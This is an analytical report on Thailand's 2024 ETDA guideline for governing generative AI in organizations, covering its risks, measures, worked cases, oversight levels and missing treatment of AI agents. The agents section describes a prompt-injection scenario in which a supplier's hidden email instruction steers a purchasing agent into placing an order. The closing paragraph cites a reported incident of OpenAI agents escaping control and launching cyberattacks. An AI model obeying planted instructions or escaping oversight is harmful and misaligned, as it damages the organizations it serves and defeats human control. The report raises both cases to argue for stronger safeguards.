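# Thailand's Generative AI Governance Guideline for Organizations (ETDA, 2024)

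## What the guideline is and where it came from

The *Generative AI Governance Guideline for Organizations* is a Thai-language handbook for companies and public bodies that use generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text, images, sound, video or code in response to a person's instruction. Thailand's Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA) issued it on 30 October 2024 with its parent ministry, the Ministry of Digital Economy and Society. Following it is voluntary. The handbook is a little over fifty pages long and is for executives and the staff who help decide how their organization uses the technology.

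The AI Governance Center (AIGC), a unit within ETDA, wrote the guideline. The closing page credits six people: Sak Segkhoonthod, a senior adviser at ETDA; Rojana Lamlert, who leads the AIGC team; and four specialists. The 2024 guideline extends the AIGC's 2023 guideline for executives, which covered AI in general.

### The five parts

The guideline opens with definitions and a list of the kinds of output generative AI can produce. Part two describes six uses and eight limitations. Each use comes with an office example, such as a personnel department drafting job descriptions and interview questions, a finance department analysing ten years of accounts for its executives, or a design team making a publicity video without filming anything.

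The guideline also uses short examples to illustrate the limitations of generative AI. For confabulation (output that sounds credible but is false), a user asks for share tips and gets a convincing recommendation to invest in a company that does not exist. In other examples, a teacher who marks essays with AI cannot explain why a student got a particular mark, and a company's AI describes the same vacancy differently to different applicants. The other five limitations are weak judgement, biased or unethical content, an inability to replace professional expertise, a lack of human experience, and out-of-date information. A note beneath the last one adds that ChatGPT, Gemini and Bing had begun to include material from the internet in their answers, so this limitation was already becoming outdated when ETDA published the guideline.

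Part three, on risk, is the longest and covers twelve risks, nine ways of managing them and two worked cases. Part four covers how an organization can adopt generative AI, from buying a finished tool to training its own model. Part five presents the framework of the 2023 guideline with added points specific to generative AI.

### The technical terms

The Generative AI Governance Guideline for Organizations explains what is new about generative AI by contrasting it with "traditional AI". Developers design traditional AI to predict, decide or recommend using data it has learned from. The guideline's examples are a system that forecasts sales, one that diagnoses lung disease from X-rays and one that suggests products to shoppers. Unlike these systems, generative AI produces new content. A person types in a prompt, which is a text or instruction, and the system produces something that resembles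 its training data and fits the prompt.

The contrast between generative AI and older AI is useful, but the two overlap. One of the six uses the guideline lists for generative AI is analysing data and making recommendations, which is also how it describes the job of older AI. The two differ more in how they work than in what an office uses them for.

Most of the advice concerns large language models, the kind of generative AI that takes in and produces language. The guideline's examples are ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. Such a model estimates how likely each possible next word is given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. This process doesn't check whether the resulting sentence is true, so a fluent answer can be false. The choice of word also usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce different answers.

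The guideline then describes four ways of using such a model, from simplest to most complex, and sorts organizations into three kinds by which they choose.

- An adopter uses a ready-made tool and writes prompts for it. The guideline's example is a marketing team that drafts copy with Microsoft 365 Copilot.
- A customizer adapts an existing model, in one of two ways. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches the organization's own documents for passages that bear on a question and hands them to the model, which answers from them. A customer service chatbot that draws on product information and frequently asked questions works like this. With fine-tuning, developers train an existing model further on chosen data to specialize it.
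- A maker trains a model from the start on its own data, a step known as pre-training. Here the authors imagine a fund management company that builds a model skilled in finance and in Thai, to advise customers on financial products.

An organization can be more than one of these at once. The guideline advises it to settle its goal before picking the method.

Putting RAG and fine-tuning in one category hides a difference that matters for governance. In RAG, the documents stay outside the model, so an organization that finds a wrong or confidential file, such as a personnel record, can delete it and the system will stop retrieving it. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so removing what it learned from a file is much harder.

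### Thai AI policy before 2024

The guideline followed about three years of policy documents. The earliest was a national code of ethics, the *Thailand AI Ethics Guideline*, which Kiattisin, Chansutthirangkun and colleagues drew up at Mahidol University for the office of the national digital economy commission. Its six principles are that AI should serve competitiveness and sustainable development; comply with law, ethics and international standards; be transparent, with people accountable for its effects; be secure and protect privacy; be fair; and be reliable. Some of the detailed provisions are quite firm, such as those under law and ethics that humans should remain the ones who decide and that nobody should use AI to determine the course of a person's life.

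The cabinet approved the code in 2021, according to the OECD.AI Policy Navigator's entry *AI Governance Guideline for Executives* (2025). In 2022 Thailand set up a National AI Committee chaired by the prime minister, and the cabinet approved a national AI strategy and action plan for 2022 to 2027. One of the strategy's five pillars covers ethical, legal and social questions. The others are infrastructure, people, technology and innovation, and the promotion of AI use. ETDA also founded the AIGC in 2022, originally called the AI Governance Clinic, to lead the work on governance.

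Few organizations seem to have put the ethics code into practice. The OECD.AI entry describes its implementation as limited and gives this as the reason for the 2023 guideline, which ETDA meant to be more practical and easier to understand. The code's design probably contributed to its limited use. Kiattisin and colleagues turned their principles into 39 management processes, of which 28 are for researchers, developers and service providers, six for regulators and only five for users. The code therefore had little guidance for a firm whose staff only used a chatbot.

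In a Bangkok Post explainer on AI governance, Segkhoonthod said that the AIGC had received many inquiries from organizations about whether using tools such as ChatGPT was legal and ethical. He linked the Thai guidelines to UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which inspired them, but the inquiries he described were more practical, about what people were allowed to do with a new tool at work.

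### The launch

Some weeks before publication, ETDA's executive director, Chaichana Mitrpant, said that guidelines on the risks of generative AI would come "by next month", according to Bangkok Post's *Survey says strong appetite to adopt AI among Thai firms*. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued DE and ETDA Generative AI Governance Guideline for Organisations* dates the guideline to 30 October 2024 and lists the ministry and ETDA as joint issuers, acting through the AIGC.

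The minister, Prasert Jantararuangthong, presented the guideline. According to Bangkok Post's *DES Ministry unveils latest GenAI guidelines*, he argued that many industries were adopting generative AI quickly, which brought risks to privacy and data security and could affect employees and society. He called the guideline a step towards balancing use of the technology against management of its risks, in line with existing law. He also wanted it to promote AI by helping organizations use it more efficiently and raising readiness "in all sectors". The newspaper described the text as the "latest version" of the ministry's generative AI guidelines, which is a little misleading because its predecessor covered AI in general.

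### The adoption survey

Prasert backed this up with a survey that he said showed AI adoption in Thailand had "expanded significantly". Bangkok Post reported the results as shares of "people", but they are shares of organizations. The figures come from ETDA's *AI Readiness Measurement* (2024), which the agency ran with the National Science and Technology Development Agency (NSTDA). The researchers approached 3,758 public and private organizations in ten sectors in the summer of 2024, and 580 replied. The 2023 edition had 565 respondents.

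| Position on AI | 2023 (565 organizations) | 2024 (580 organizations) |
|---|---|---|
| Already using it | 86 (15.2%) | 103 (17.8%) |
| Considering it | 320 (56.6%) | 425 (73.3%) |
| No need now | 159 (28.2%) | 52 (8.9%) |

The mix-up matters because 17.8% of organizations is a very different claim from 17.8% of Thais. Bangkok Post described the 8.9% in the bottom row as "not interested", but ETDA's label is "No Need Now", and the Thai wording beneath it adds that these organizations want support.

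The figures also don't show that use had expanded significantly. The number of organizations using AI rose by 17, and their share rose by 2.6 percentage points. Even if both samples had been random, the standard error of that difference would be about 2.2 points, so chance alone could easily account for it. The samples were hardly random, because about 15% of the organizations approached in 2024 replied, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to do so. The shift from "no need" to "considering" is far too large to be sampling noise, though the low response rate could still have distorted it. The survey mostly recorded a change of attitude. Organizations still considering AI listed learning more about it and waiting for a policy from their executives among their main concerns, and a handbook for executives could help with both.

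The survey provides little information about generative AI in particular, since only 25 organizations answered the question about how they used it. Product development and research was the most common use, at 18.4% of the uses they named, ahead of marketing, sales and customer service at 16.7%. The most common answer to ETDA's question about obstacles was a shortage of skilled staff, at 18.3% of answers. Unclear rules and laws made up about 13%, and a lack of governance over generative AI about 12%.

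The governance results are a stronger reason for the guideline than the adoption rate. ETDA scored the 103 organizations already using AI on five aspects of readiness, and the average was 55.1%. Governance scored 46.9%, lower than every other aspect except technology. Fewer than half of these organizations had put the national ethics principles into practice three years after the cabinet approved them.

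The latest edition appears to be the 2026 survey by NECTEC, NSTDA's computing centre, which covered 574 public and private organizations, again in ten sectors. EconoTimes' *Thai SME Federation Seeks State Aid for Smaller Firms' AI Use* (2026) reports that 43.8% of small organizations and 67.2% of large ones had adopted AI. There is no overall rate to compare with the 17.8% for 2024, but if NECTEC asked the question in the same way, even the small organizations were using AI at about two and a half times that rate. Of the organizations using AI, 49.4% had not measured the results and another 37.0% were still collecting data.

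Other counts differ a good deal. For 2024, BDE's *The Landscape of AI Adoption in Thai Businesses*, a Thai government page, puts ETDA's 17.8% next to an Amazon Web Services estimate that 32% of Thai businesses had adopted AI. The page treats the two figures as consistent, although they are 14 percentage points apart. For individuals, Bangkokbiznews' report on the *Thailand Digital Outlook* (2026) cites a government survey of more than 46,000 respondents, of whom 31.56% had started using AI.

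### What the authors drew on

The reference list has sixteen entries. Three are foreign public frameworks, all from 2024: a profile of generative AI risks by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, and the British government's framework for using generative AI in its own departments. ETDA's 2023 guideline is the only Thai source.

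The other twelve come from commercial publishers. Six are from consultancies and market analysts (four from McKinsey and one each from BCG and Gartner), and six are from companies that sell AI products or related software (Google, Microsoft, Databricks and SAP). The list omits academic research, Thai statutes and the national ethics code.

The reliance on vendor sources hardly matters for definitions and office examples, since a vendor can explain RAG well. It matters more for the limitations, where the only listed source specifically on the subject is a set of cards by SAP, and for the choice between buying a tool and building one, in which vendors have an interest. Readers also cannot trace most individual claims, because the guideline seldom names a source in the running text. The two it does name are the 2023 guideline, which supplies the framework for part five, and the April 2024 draft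 of the NIST profile, which is the source of the twelve risks.

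## The risks it names and the controls it recommends

The twelve risks in the *Generative AI Governance Guideline for Organizations* follow NIST's April 2024 draft in the same order and, except for the first, under the same English names. NIST called the first risk "CBRN Information" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), while ETDA calls it "CBRN Weapons". *NIST Updates AI RMF as Mandated by the White House Executive*, a summary by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, reproduces the draft's definitions. NIST's final version, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), replaced the draft in July 2024, three months before ETDA published its guideline.

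| Risk in the guideline | What it covers there | Name in NIST's final version |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN Weapons | Content that helps someone make such weapons | CBRN Information or Capabilities |
| Confabulation | Credible but false content | Same |
| Dangerous or Violent Recommendations | Advice that incites or threatens violence; fake media that mislead people about a person or organization | Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content |
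| Data Privacy | Personal data in training sets that leaks or turns up in output | Same |
| Environmental | Energy use and carbon emissions from training models | Environmental Impacts |
| Human-AI Configuration | Too much or too little trust in output; misuse and unsafe use | Same |
| Information Integrity | Use of AI to make and spread false or distorted information | Same |
| Information Security | Hackers who use AI; attacks on the AI itself | Same |
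| Intellectual Property | Output that resembles protected work; unauthorized use of a person's likeness | Same |
| Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Obscene or sexually abusive output | Same |
| Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization | Negative, biased or divisive content that spreads widely | Harmful Bias or Homogenization |
| Value Chain and Component Integration | Unchecked training material from third parties | Same |

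NIST renamed four risk categories between its draft and final version and changed what some of them cover. It moved hate speech from toxicity and bias to the category for dangerous and violent content, so a Thai company that logs its risks under ETDA's headings would file a hateful chatbot reply under a different category from a partner that uses NIST's final headings. NIST also removed deliberate misuse by humans from its definition of human-AI configuration, where ETDA still has it, and extended the environmental risk from training models to operating them. ETDA mentions only training, although an organization that adopts a model doesn't train it and affects energy use only through daily use.

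ETDA's own cuts probably matter more to Thai readers than the changes NIST made. The draft's definition of toxicity and bias included worse performance in languages other than English, but ETDA left this out. ASEAN (2025), the Southeast Asian regional bloc, wrote in its guide to generative AI that the limited performance and cultural sensitivity of leading Western models had held back Thai-language applications. A Thai company that buys a tool based on its English results would want to know about this risk. ETDA also dropped "biological" from the Thai description of the weapons risk, apparently by mistake, since the English name beside it still includes the word.

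### Limitations and risks

The guideline's second part distinguishes limitations, which are things the technology does badly, from risks, which are harms that could follow from a fault in the model, a careless user or an attacker. In one of ETDA's examples of a limitation, a patient with stomach pain asks an AI for advice. It recommends an antacid because that works for similar symptoms, but the patient has a pancreas problem and the drug may make it worse. The limitation is that AI can't replace professional expertise. The harm comes when the patient trusts the answer, a risk that belongs under human-AI configuration in the guideline's list.

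ETDA doesn't draw these connections itself, and its lists of limitations and risks only partly overlap. Confabulation and biased content are on both lists, while copyright, energy use and hacking are only among the risks. Two limitations have no clear counterpart among the twelve risks: outputs can be hard to explain, and answers to the same question can vary. An organization that builds its risk register from the twelve risks alone could miss both problems. The teacher who can't explain a student's mark, for example, would have no obvious heading to report it under.

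### The nine measures

ETDA offers nine ways of managing the risks and presents them as examples to which organizations can add.

1. Set up a governance structure, with rules that fit the actual uses and clear duties.
2. Keep checking compliance with laws and regulations, and update internal rules to match.
3. Foster an ethical culture by training staff and checking that they follow good practice.
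4. Ensure human oversight, so that people don't rely on AI too much.
5. Have departments work together, from assessing risks to designing the response.
6. Improve data governance, including accuracy, privacy and the use of data with AI.
7. Monitor, evaluate and improve the system before and after launch, using feedback from users.
8. Assess products and services from outside, including tools, models and datasets.
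9. Establish cybersecurity: encrypt important data, review access rights and guard against intrusion and leaks.

NIST's draft had more than 400 possible actions, according to Hogan Lovells' *US National Institute of Standards and Technology issues draft guidance on AI*. Nine is far more manageable for an executive, but each one is very broad. For example, a manager who accepts that data governance needs improving still has to work out which files staff should keep out of a chatbot.

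The guideline has no general list matching risks to measures. ETDA matches them only in its two worked examples, which cover four risks and six measures. The examples do not show how to respond to the other eight risks, or how to apply cooperation between departments, assessment of outside products or cybersecurity.

### Confabulation and false information

ETDA's definition of confabulation covers credible falsehoods and output that contradicts what the model wrote earlier in the same context. A model might confuse people, places or the details of historical events, and someone might then use the result. NIST's final definition also includes output that departs from the prompt or other input, which is useful for offices because it covers a summary that misreports its source document.

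ETDA defines information integrity risk as the risk that people will use generative AI to create and spread misinformation, which is false, or disinformation, which is deliberately distorted, and so damage trust in individuals, organizations and society. NIST suggests one possible grouping of the twelve risks that separates this kind of human misuse from confabulation, which it treats as a technical fault.

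Confabulation and threats to information integrity can occur separately. If a fraudster asks a model for a fake video of a bank's chairman announcing a collapse and gets it, the video seriously threatens information integrity, but the model hasn't confabulated because it followed its instructions. If a model invents a contract clause and an employee notices and deletes it, the model has confabulated, but nobody outside the organization has seen the result. The two risks overlap when staff publish a false answer without checking it, and NIST mentions confabulation as one source of accidental misinformation.

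The distinction between confabulation and disinformation also affects which controls can work. An employee who checks AI output can catch a confabulation before it leaves the organization. But all nine measures concern an organization's own systems and use of AI, so they offer a company little help against disinformation that outsiders make about it.

### Privacy and intellectual property

ETDA warns that training data may contain personal data such as identity card details, medical histories and addresses, which an attacker may extract or the model may include in its output. It adds that such output can lead to biased or discriminatory treatment of the person concerned. NIST also warns that a model may correctly infer sensitive facts about someone by combining scattered pieces of information, even if nobody has disclosed those facts. ETDA leaves out this risk, and removing personal data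 from a training set wouldn't fully prevent it.

The measures most relevant to privacy are data governance and cybersecurity. For data governance, ETDA advises organizations to set rules for using data with generative AI, manage the data systematically, check its accuracy, protect privacy and understand the data's context before training a model on it. For cybersecurity, it names the risks of unauthorized access, hacking, breaches and leaks.

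The intellectual property risk is that output may infringe someone's rights because the model has memorized protected material or produces something similar. ETDA also mentions the unauthorized use of a person's identity or distinctive features, and notes that intellectual property law may not protect against this. Both NIST versions list the exposure of trade secrets under this risk, but ETDA omits it. The controls for this risk are in the bank case, where ETDA recommends reviewing the law and having a person approve the output.

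### The human resources chatbot

In the first case, an organization gives its employees a chatbot that answers questions about benefits, pay and performance results. It saves the human resources department work, but some employees report that it gives wrong answers and discloses confidential material, such as appraisal reports and personal data. ETDA identifies two risks: confabulation, when the chatbot describes benefits that don't exist, and breach of privacy, when it uses one employee's personal data to answer another.

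ETDA recommends that the organization monitor the chatbot for false answers by adding a button employees can use to mark an answer as right or wrong, studying the causes of errors, and improving the system, for example with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). RAG is a sensible suggestion, since a chatbot that answers from the actual benefits policy is less likely to invent one. The button is a weaker control, because employees who ask about parental leave usually don't know the answer and may mark a plausible wrong one as right. Testing the chatbot before launch with questions whose answers the department already knows would catch more errors. The seventh measure calls for evaluation before use, but the case doesn't apply it.

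For the disclosure, ETDA recommends data governance, in which the organization controls access to sensitive data and clearly defines which kinds of data are suitable for use with generative AI. These controls address the cause of the leak, and they have to be in place before any move to RAG. If the search covers every file in the department without checking what the user is allowed to see, RAG could make the leak worse by giving the model a colleague's appraisal. A safe system would retrieve only documents the user is allowed to see, or exclude appraisals altogether.

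The case ends with these improvements. ETDA doesn't discuss whether to suspend the chatbot in the meantime or tell the employee whose appraisal a colleague read. That employee is unlikely to press the feedback button, since they never saw the chatbot's answer.

### The bank advertisement

In the second case, a bank's marketing department uses generative AI to write advertisements for credit card promotions. ETDA finds three risks:

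- Confabulation, if the AI misstates the card's benefits and staff pass this on to customers unchecked.
- Information integrity, if the published advertisement leaves out conditions or contradicts the bank's policy.
- Intellectual property, if the text resembles a protected advertisement or other marketing copy on the internet.

The example of confabulation includes staff passing on the error, so it overlaps with information integrity. An incomplete advertisement shows the difference more clearly. Every statement in it may be true, so the model hasn't invented anything, but a customer who reads about cashback without the minimum spend is still misled.

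ETDA lists four measures for the case. The bank makes marketing staff responsible for checking output before customers see it. It designs the process so that a person accepts or rejects each piece of content. It reviews copyright and other relevant law, along with the AI provider's policies and terms. It also trains staff to verify information and report unsuitable output.

These steps suit the misstated terms well because the bank has an authoritative list of conditions, and a reviewer can compare the advertisement with it line by line. Giving the model that list through RAG would also help. ETDA suggests this for the chatbot but doesn't mention RAG in the bank case.

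Resemblance to protected work is much harder to check, because no reviewer has seen every advertisement on the internet. Staff who study copyright law will learn the rule but not whether a particular text breaks it, and ETDA does not suggest searching for similar material. The rule may also be unclear. NIST noted in 2024 that courts and other legal forums were still debating the status of output that resembles protected work without strictly copying it.

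### A confidential contract in a free chatbot

A third situation, which ETDA doesn't work through, is probably more familiar to most offices. Suppose an employee pastes the full text of a supplier contract into a free chatbot, using a personal account, to get a quick summary. The contract contains prices and a confidentiality clause. Even if the summary is perfect, the text leaves the company as soon as the employee sends it, and the provider may store it or use it to train later models, depending on its terms.

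*Setting the Ground Rules* (2025), by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, describes employees across industries who use generative AI in their daily work, often without official approval or clear policies.

The *Generative AI Governance Guideline for Organizations* names twelve risks, but none directly describes the problem of entering a contract into a generative AI tool. The privacy risk covers personal data, which doesn't include a price or a penalty clause. It also focuses on training data and output, while the contract is input. It would apply more clearly if the provider later trained a model on the contract and the names in it appeared in someone else's answer. The information security risk concerns attackers, and none is involved here. Trade secrets would have fit well under intellectual property, but ETDA dropped them. The closest match is human-AI configuration, which includes incorrect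 and unsafe use, but ETDA gives no example of either.

The guideline's recommended measures cover more than the risks it names. Data governance expressly includes the use of data with generative AI, and the chatbot case advises defining which data is suitable. Read broadly, this supports a list of documents, including contracts, that staff may not enter into outside tools. But the guideline never mentions what employees type or paste, so the company would have to decide on such a list itself.

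ETDA names data leakage under cybersecurity, but the specific controls wouldn't stop this leak. The employee is allowed to open the contract, so a review of access rights would find nothing wrong, and encryption doesn't prevent someone from copying text they can read. The assessment of outside products is also limited, because a company can assess only the tools it knows about. Training could help a good deal, but ETDA's examples of what staff should do, checking output and reporting errors, wouldn't prevent the disclosure.

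A compliance officer who already worries about pasted documents can therefore use the guideline to justify a ban, but a manager who hasn't thought of the problem could read the whole text without noticing it. One more sentence naming the risk could have fixed this. ASEAN's guide, published about three months later, says under privacy and confidentiality that employees may accidentally disclose confidential data while using these systems. It also mentions "shadow IT", meaning technology that staff use without their organization's approval.

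### Scoring the risks

ETDA advises each organization to consider the likelihood and impact of its risks and to bring those risks within its risk appetite, the amount of risk it has decided to accept. ETDA provides no scale for likelihood or impact and doesn't score its own two cases.

The choice of scale affects which risks an organization accepts. Suppose the employer with the chatbot scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, multiplies them and accepts any result below 10. A wrong answer about benefits might score 4 for likelihood and 2 for impact, giving 8, while a leaked appraisal might score 2 and 5, giving 10. The employer could keep the chatbot running while it corrects the benefits answers, but it would have to deal with the risk of a leak first. A different scale or threshold could reverse the decision, and two departments in the same company could easily disagree.

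English slides on ETDA's earlier guideline, *Thailand's AI Governance Guideline for Executive* (2023), list a separate risk assessment toolkit and refer to risk management standards from NIST and the International Organization for Standardization. The slides have no scoring scale either.

### Thai law and the ownership of output

The guideline repeatedly advises organizations to follow the law but names no Thai statute. Its descriptions of the privacy risk and the data governance measure don't mention the Personal Data Protection Act, and the bank case refers to copyright law only in general terms. An executive has to already know which acts apply or ask someone who does. By contrast, the national cybersecurity agency aligned its own draft AI security guideline with the Cybersecurity Act and the Personal Data Protection Act, according to Bangkok Post's *More AI guidelines on the way*.

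ETDA also doesn't say who owns what the AI produces. The intellectual property risk it names covers only whether output infringes someone else's rights. The bank in the second case would want to know whether it has any rights in the finished advertisement, since without them it might have little recourse if a competitor copied the text. A design team that makes a publicity video with AI, one of the uses ETDA recommends, would face the same question.

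## Who is accountable, and how the guideline extends the one for executives

Part five of the *Generative AI Governance Guideline for Organizations* covers who does what. ETDA took the framework of its 2023 guideline for executives, which has three components (structure, strategy and operation), and added ten short points on generative AI. Much of the detail is only in the earlier material, so an organization applying part five needs both.

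### The three components

Under structure, which concerns people, ETDA's English slides on the 2023 guideline describe a governance council that sets the direction, monitors whether AI meets its goals and stays within the rules, and evaluates the results. Its members are a senior executive with the authority to make decisions and provide resources, people from the legal, compliance, business and technical teams, and regulators or outside experts if necessary. An organization can also give the job to an existing ethics board or compliance team. Below the council, ETDA separates strategic roles, such as approving policies and overseeing risk, from implementation roles, such as building, testing and securing systems. Training covers business, technology and compliance.

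The 2024 guideline adds that, for generative AI, organizations should set a policy, define responsibilities and train people according to their duties, for example in writing prompts. Its two examples of responsibilities are that users check output before using it and report errors to their superior. These are the most concrete instructions in part five. Both apply to ordinary staff, and ETDA gives no comparable example for an executive.

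Strategy covers choosing uses for AI and managing risk. Under the 2023 guideline, an organization looks for areas where AI adds value, ranks possible uses by importance and readiness, plans its data, draws up a roadmap, and builds a prototype. It also keeps risks such as cyberattacks, poor data and unfairness within its risk appetite. Under the 2024 guideline, the organization also chooses a method, from using a ready-made tool to pre-training a model, and matches the level of human involvement to the risks described in part three.

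Operation covers a system's life cycle, from design and data preparation to monitoring, evaluation and retirement, as well as service to users. Under the 2023 slides, an organization should tell people when AI is in use, explain its limitations, show them how to stop it where that is allowed, and give them a way to report problems. In 2024 ETDA added that organizations should prepare good and current data, build in safeguards, test the system and its output thoroughly, and use feedback to improve it. Most of this assumes that the organization is building a system. A company with a chatbot subscription can test the product and collect feedback, but it can't prepare the training data.

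The 2023 guideline had three toolkits: a readiness assessment, a canvas for planning AI use, and a risk assessment. OpenGov Asia reported in September 2023 that the AIGC was preparing a pilot with more than 33 partners in health care, finance and government. The 2024 guideline has no toolkit of its own.

### Adopters, customizers and makers

What an organization can answer for depends on how much of the system it controls. ETDA divides the technology into four layers:

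- infrastructure, meaning hardware and networks
- foundation models, which are large pre-trained models such as GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro
- development platforms such as Azure AI Studio and Amazon Bedrock, where developers adapt and deploy models
- applications, the finished tools that people use, such as the Claude assistant

The 2024 guideline specifies which layers adopters, customizers and makers should focus on, but not what each group can be accountable for. The last two columns below are inferred from what each group controls.

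| Kind and example | Layers to understand | Can answer for | Depends on others for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter: a marketing team using Microsoft 365 Copilot, or designers using DALL-E | Applications | Choice of tool, what staff enter, what they publish | The model's training, updates and built-in safeguards |
| Customizer: a customer service chatbot that uses RAG | Foundation models, platforms, applications | The same, plus its documents, access rights and any fine-tuning data | The original model's training and faults |
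| Maker: a fund management company's own financial model | Infrastructure, foundation models, platforms | The same, plus the model's design, training and testing | Any rented computing or outside datasets |

Suppose a supplier updates its model and the marketing team's tool starts leaving conditions out of advertisements. The team can still answer for each advertisement, because someone chose to publish it. But the team can't explain why the tool changed, or fix it, without the supplier's help. ETDA's measure on outside products doesn't suggest contract terms to secure that help, such as notice of model changes or cooperation in investigating errors.

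ETDA's advice to adopters also looks too narrow. A company that understands only the application may not know whose model it uses or whether the supplier trains that model on customers' prompts. The maker's list leaves out applications, although the fund management company would need one to reach its customers.

Customizers have the most difficulty working out who was at fault. If a RAG chatbot tells a customer the wrong refund period, the search may have retrieved an old policy, which is the company's responsibility. Or the model may have answered incorrectly from the right policy, which is at least partly a fault in the supplier's product. The company can tell the difference only if it records which passages the model received with each question. Fine-tuning makes fault even harder to trace, because the effects of the company's data and the supplier's training are mixed in one model.

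SEC Thailand, the securities regulator, draws this line more clearly in its *Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework and Handbook* (2026), which divides roles into developer, customizer and user. A customizer isn't responsible for the core of the model, but can determine the system's behaviour, scope and degree of autonomy through the system's design and connections to other systems. The regulator also applies the developer and customizer roles to people or teams, which is more useful for accountability than labelling a whole company, since one company may contain all three roles.

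### In, over and out of the loop

ETDA's 2023 slides describe three levels of human involvement:

- **Human-in-the-loop:** people make all the decisions and AI only gives information or recommendations, as when it helps a doctor diagnose a disease.
- **Human-over-the-loop:** AI works or decides automatically, but people can intervene or stop it. The example is a camera system that inspects products and that staff can pause if it makes errors.
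- **Human-out-of-the-loop:** AI works or decides automatically and people cannot intervene or stop it. The examples are chatbots and product recommendations based on customer behaviour.

Organizations can base the choice on the level of risk, the severity of the possible harm, whether anyone can remedy it, and whether human intervention is feasible. ASEAN's (2024) general guide to AI governance has the same three levels and also bases the choice on a risk assessment.

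Letting a chatbot answer without human review is reasonable when it suggests shoes to shoppers, but not for the human resources chatbot in the 2024 guideline, which disclosed appraisals. That leak shows the risk is high. An employee could be seriously harmed if colleagues read a bad appraisal, and the employer can't undo the disclosure as it could correct a wrong answer about dental cover. Only feasibility favours automation, because human resources staff don't have time to approve every answer. But they could probably handle the smaller number of questions that involve personal records.

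The definition of "out of the loop" also fits chatbots poorly. An employer can nearly always switch its chatbot off, so by ETDA's wording most workplace chatbots are "over the loop". By "out of the loop", ETDA probably meant that nobody reviews an answer before it goes out. Such a review is a very different safeguard from an off switch, because it can prevent the first leak rather than only later ones.

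The 2024 guideline tells organizations to choose how people and generative AI work together based on the risk and possible harm. It doesn't explain the three levels again, and its rule leaves out remedy and feasibility. For the human resources chatbot, the rule seems to require at least two of the levels. The chatbot could answer general questions about benefits automatically, while someone reads a sample of the answers and can suspend it. Questions about pay or appraisals would go to a member of staff.

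ETDA doesn't apply its rule to the chatbot case or set a level of human involvement for it. But in the bank case, it wants a person to accept or reject each piece of content, even though a draft advertisement is much easier to fix than a leaked appraisal.

### The limits of checking the output

The user's duty to check output suits a marketing employee reviewing a draft, but not the 2024 guideline's own examples of a customizer and a maker. The customer service chatbot and the fund management company's model in those examples both serve customers directly, so the first person to see an answer is a customer, who has no duty to the company to check it and often couldn't.

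Checking can fail even when an employee sees every result. A reviewer with 20 hours a week for 200 AI drafts has six minutes for each. If the department uses AI to produce 2,000 drafts a week and doesn't add reviewers, each draft gets 36 seconds. If one draft in 50 has a serious error, the reviewer will see about 49 good drafts for every bad one and could easily stop reading closely. The 2024 guideline lists excessive trust in output as a risk, but its main defence is a check by the same people who may trust the output too much.

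An employer could make the check more reliable by limiting how many drafts each reviewer handles and occasionally inserting known errors to see how many the reviewers catch. ETDA says organizations should verify that staff follow good practice, but it doesn't say how. SEC Thailand defines human oversight more strictly, as a mechanism that enables an assigned person to supervise an AI system effectively, which 36 seconds per draft would hardly allow.

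Thai guidance still relies on users. According to CDO Magazine, a draft safety guide for Thai citizens encourages them to verify outputs independently and to treat AI as an aid to human judgement. That is sensible advice for someone using a chatbot at home, but a company can also change its processes in addition to warning users.

### AI agents

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks by planning steps and using other software. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* says that generative AI may describe what should be done, while an agent can attempt to do it. The 2024 guideline defines generative AI by the content it produces and doesn't discuss agents, which was understandable in October 2024 but is a serious gap now.

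A purchasing agent might read suppliers' emails, compare quotes, place an order and send the manager a summary. By the time the manager can check the summary, the agent has already spent the money. A supplier could also hide an instruction in an email telling the agent to choose that supplier's quote. This is a form of prompt injection, which the guideline mentions under information security. Such an attack on a chatbot might produce a bad answer that an employee could reject, but on an agent it could produce a binding order.

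A company can still follow the guideline's advice to match human involvement to risk, build in safeguards and test the agent before use. The 2023 factor of whether anyone can remedy the harm is especially useful for agents. An agent could book a refundable hotel room on its own, but should wait for approval before it pays a new supplier or deletes a file. ETDA left this factor out of the 2024 text, which matters more for agents than it did for drafting tools.

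Other governments have gone further. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) updated its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in June 2026. The framework covers agents that organizations build or buy, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Governance Frameworks Offer a Roadmap for Managing Risks Unique to Agentic* (2026) lists the framework's four main measures: assess and limit the risks before deployment, make the people who oversee agents more accountable, use technical controls, and enable end users to take responsibility for managing risks. An important concept is the agent's "action-space", which includes the tools it can use. The purchasing company could narrow this space by letting the agent prepare orders but not send them.

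The *Agentic AI addendum* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency requires government agencies to make a human accountable for decisions that result from agents, and suggests defining which actions and decisions each agent handles. This works better than a general duty to check output, because someone is responsible for the agent even when nobody sees a particular step. That person still needs records and the power to stop the agent to be accountable in more than name.

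There is some Thai material on agents, but it comes from financial regulation. Mondaq's *Thailand drafts AI risk management guidelines for financial service providers* reports that the draft's definition of AI expressly included agents. Mondaq's *Thailand issues AI risk management guidelines for financial service providers* reports that the final version calls for human oversight in proportion to risk and impact. SEC Thailand's handbook gives examples of triggers for suspending or reviewing an agentic system. For trading, it calls for a person in the loop at the final step so the firm can stop abnormal orders in time.

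ETDA does not appear to have issued agent-specific guidance by late November 2026. Post Today's *เปิดแนวทางธรรมาภิบาล AI ในอุตสาหกรรมต่างๆ จากต่างประเทศมาถึงไทย* (2026) describes ETDA's framework in terms of the same three components. The newspaper itself treats agents as a reason for stronger governance, and cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped control and caused widespread cyberattacks.

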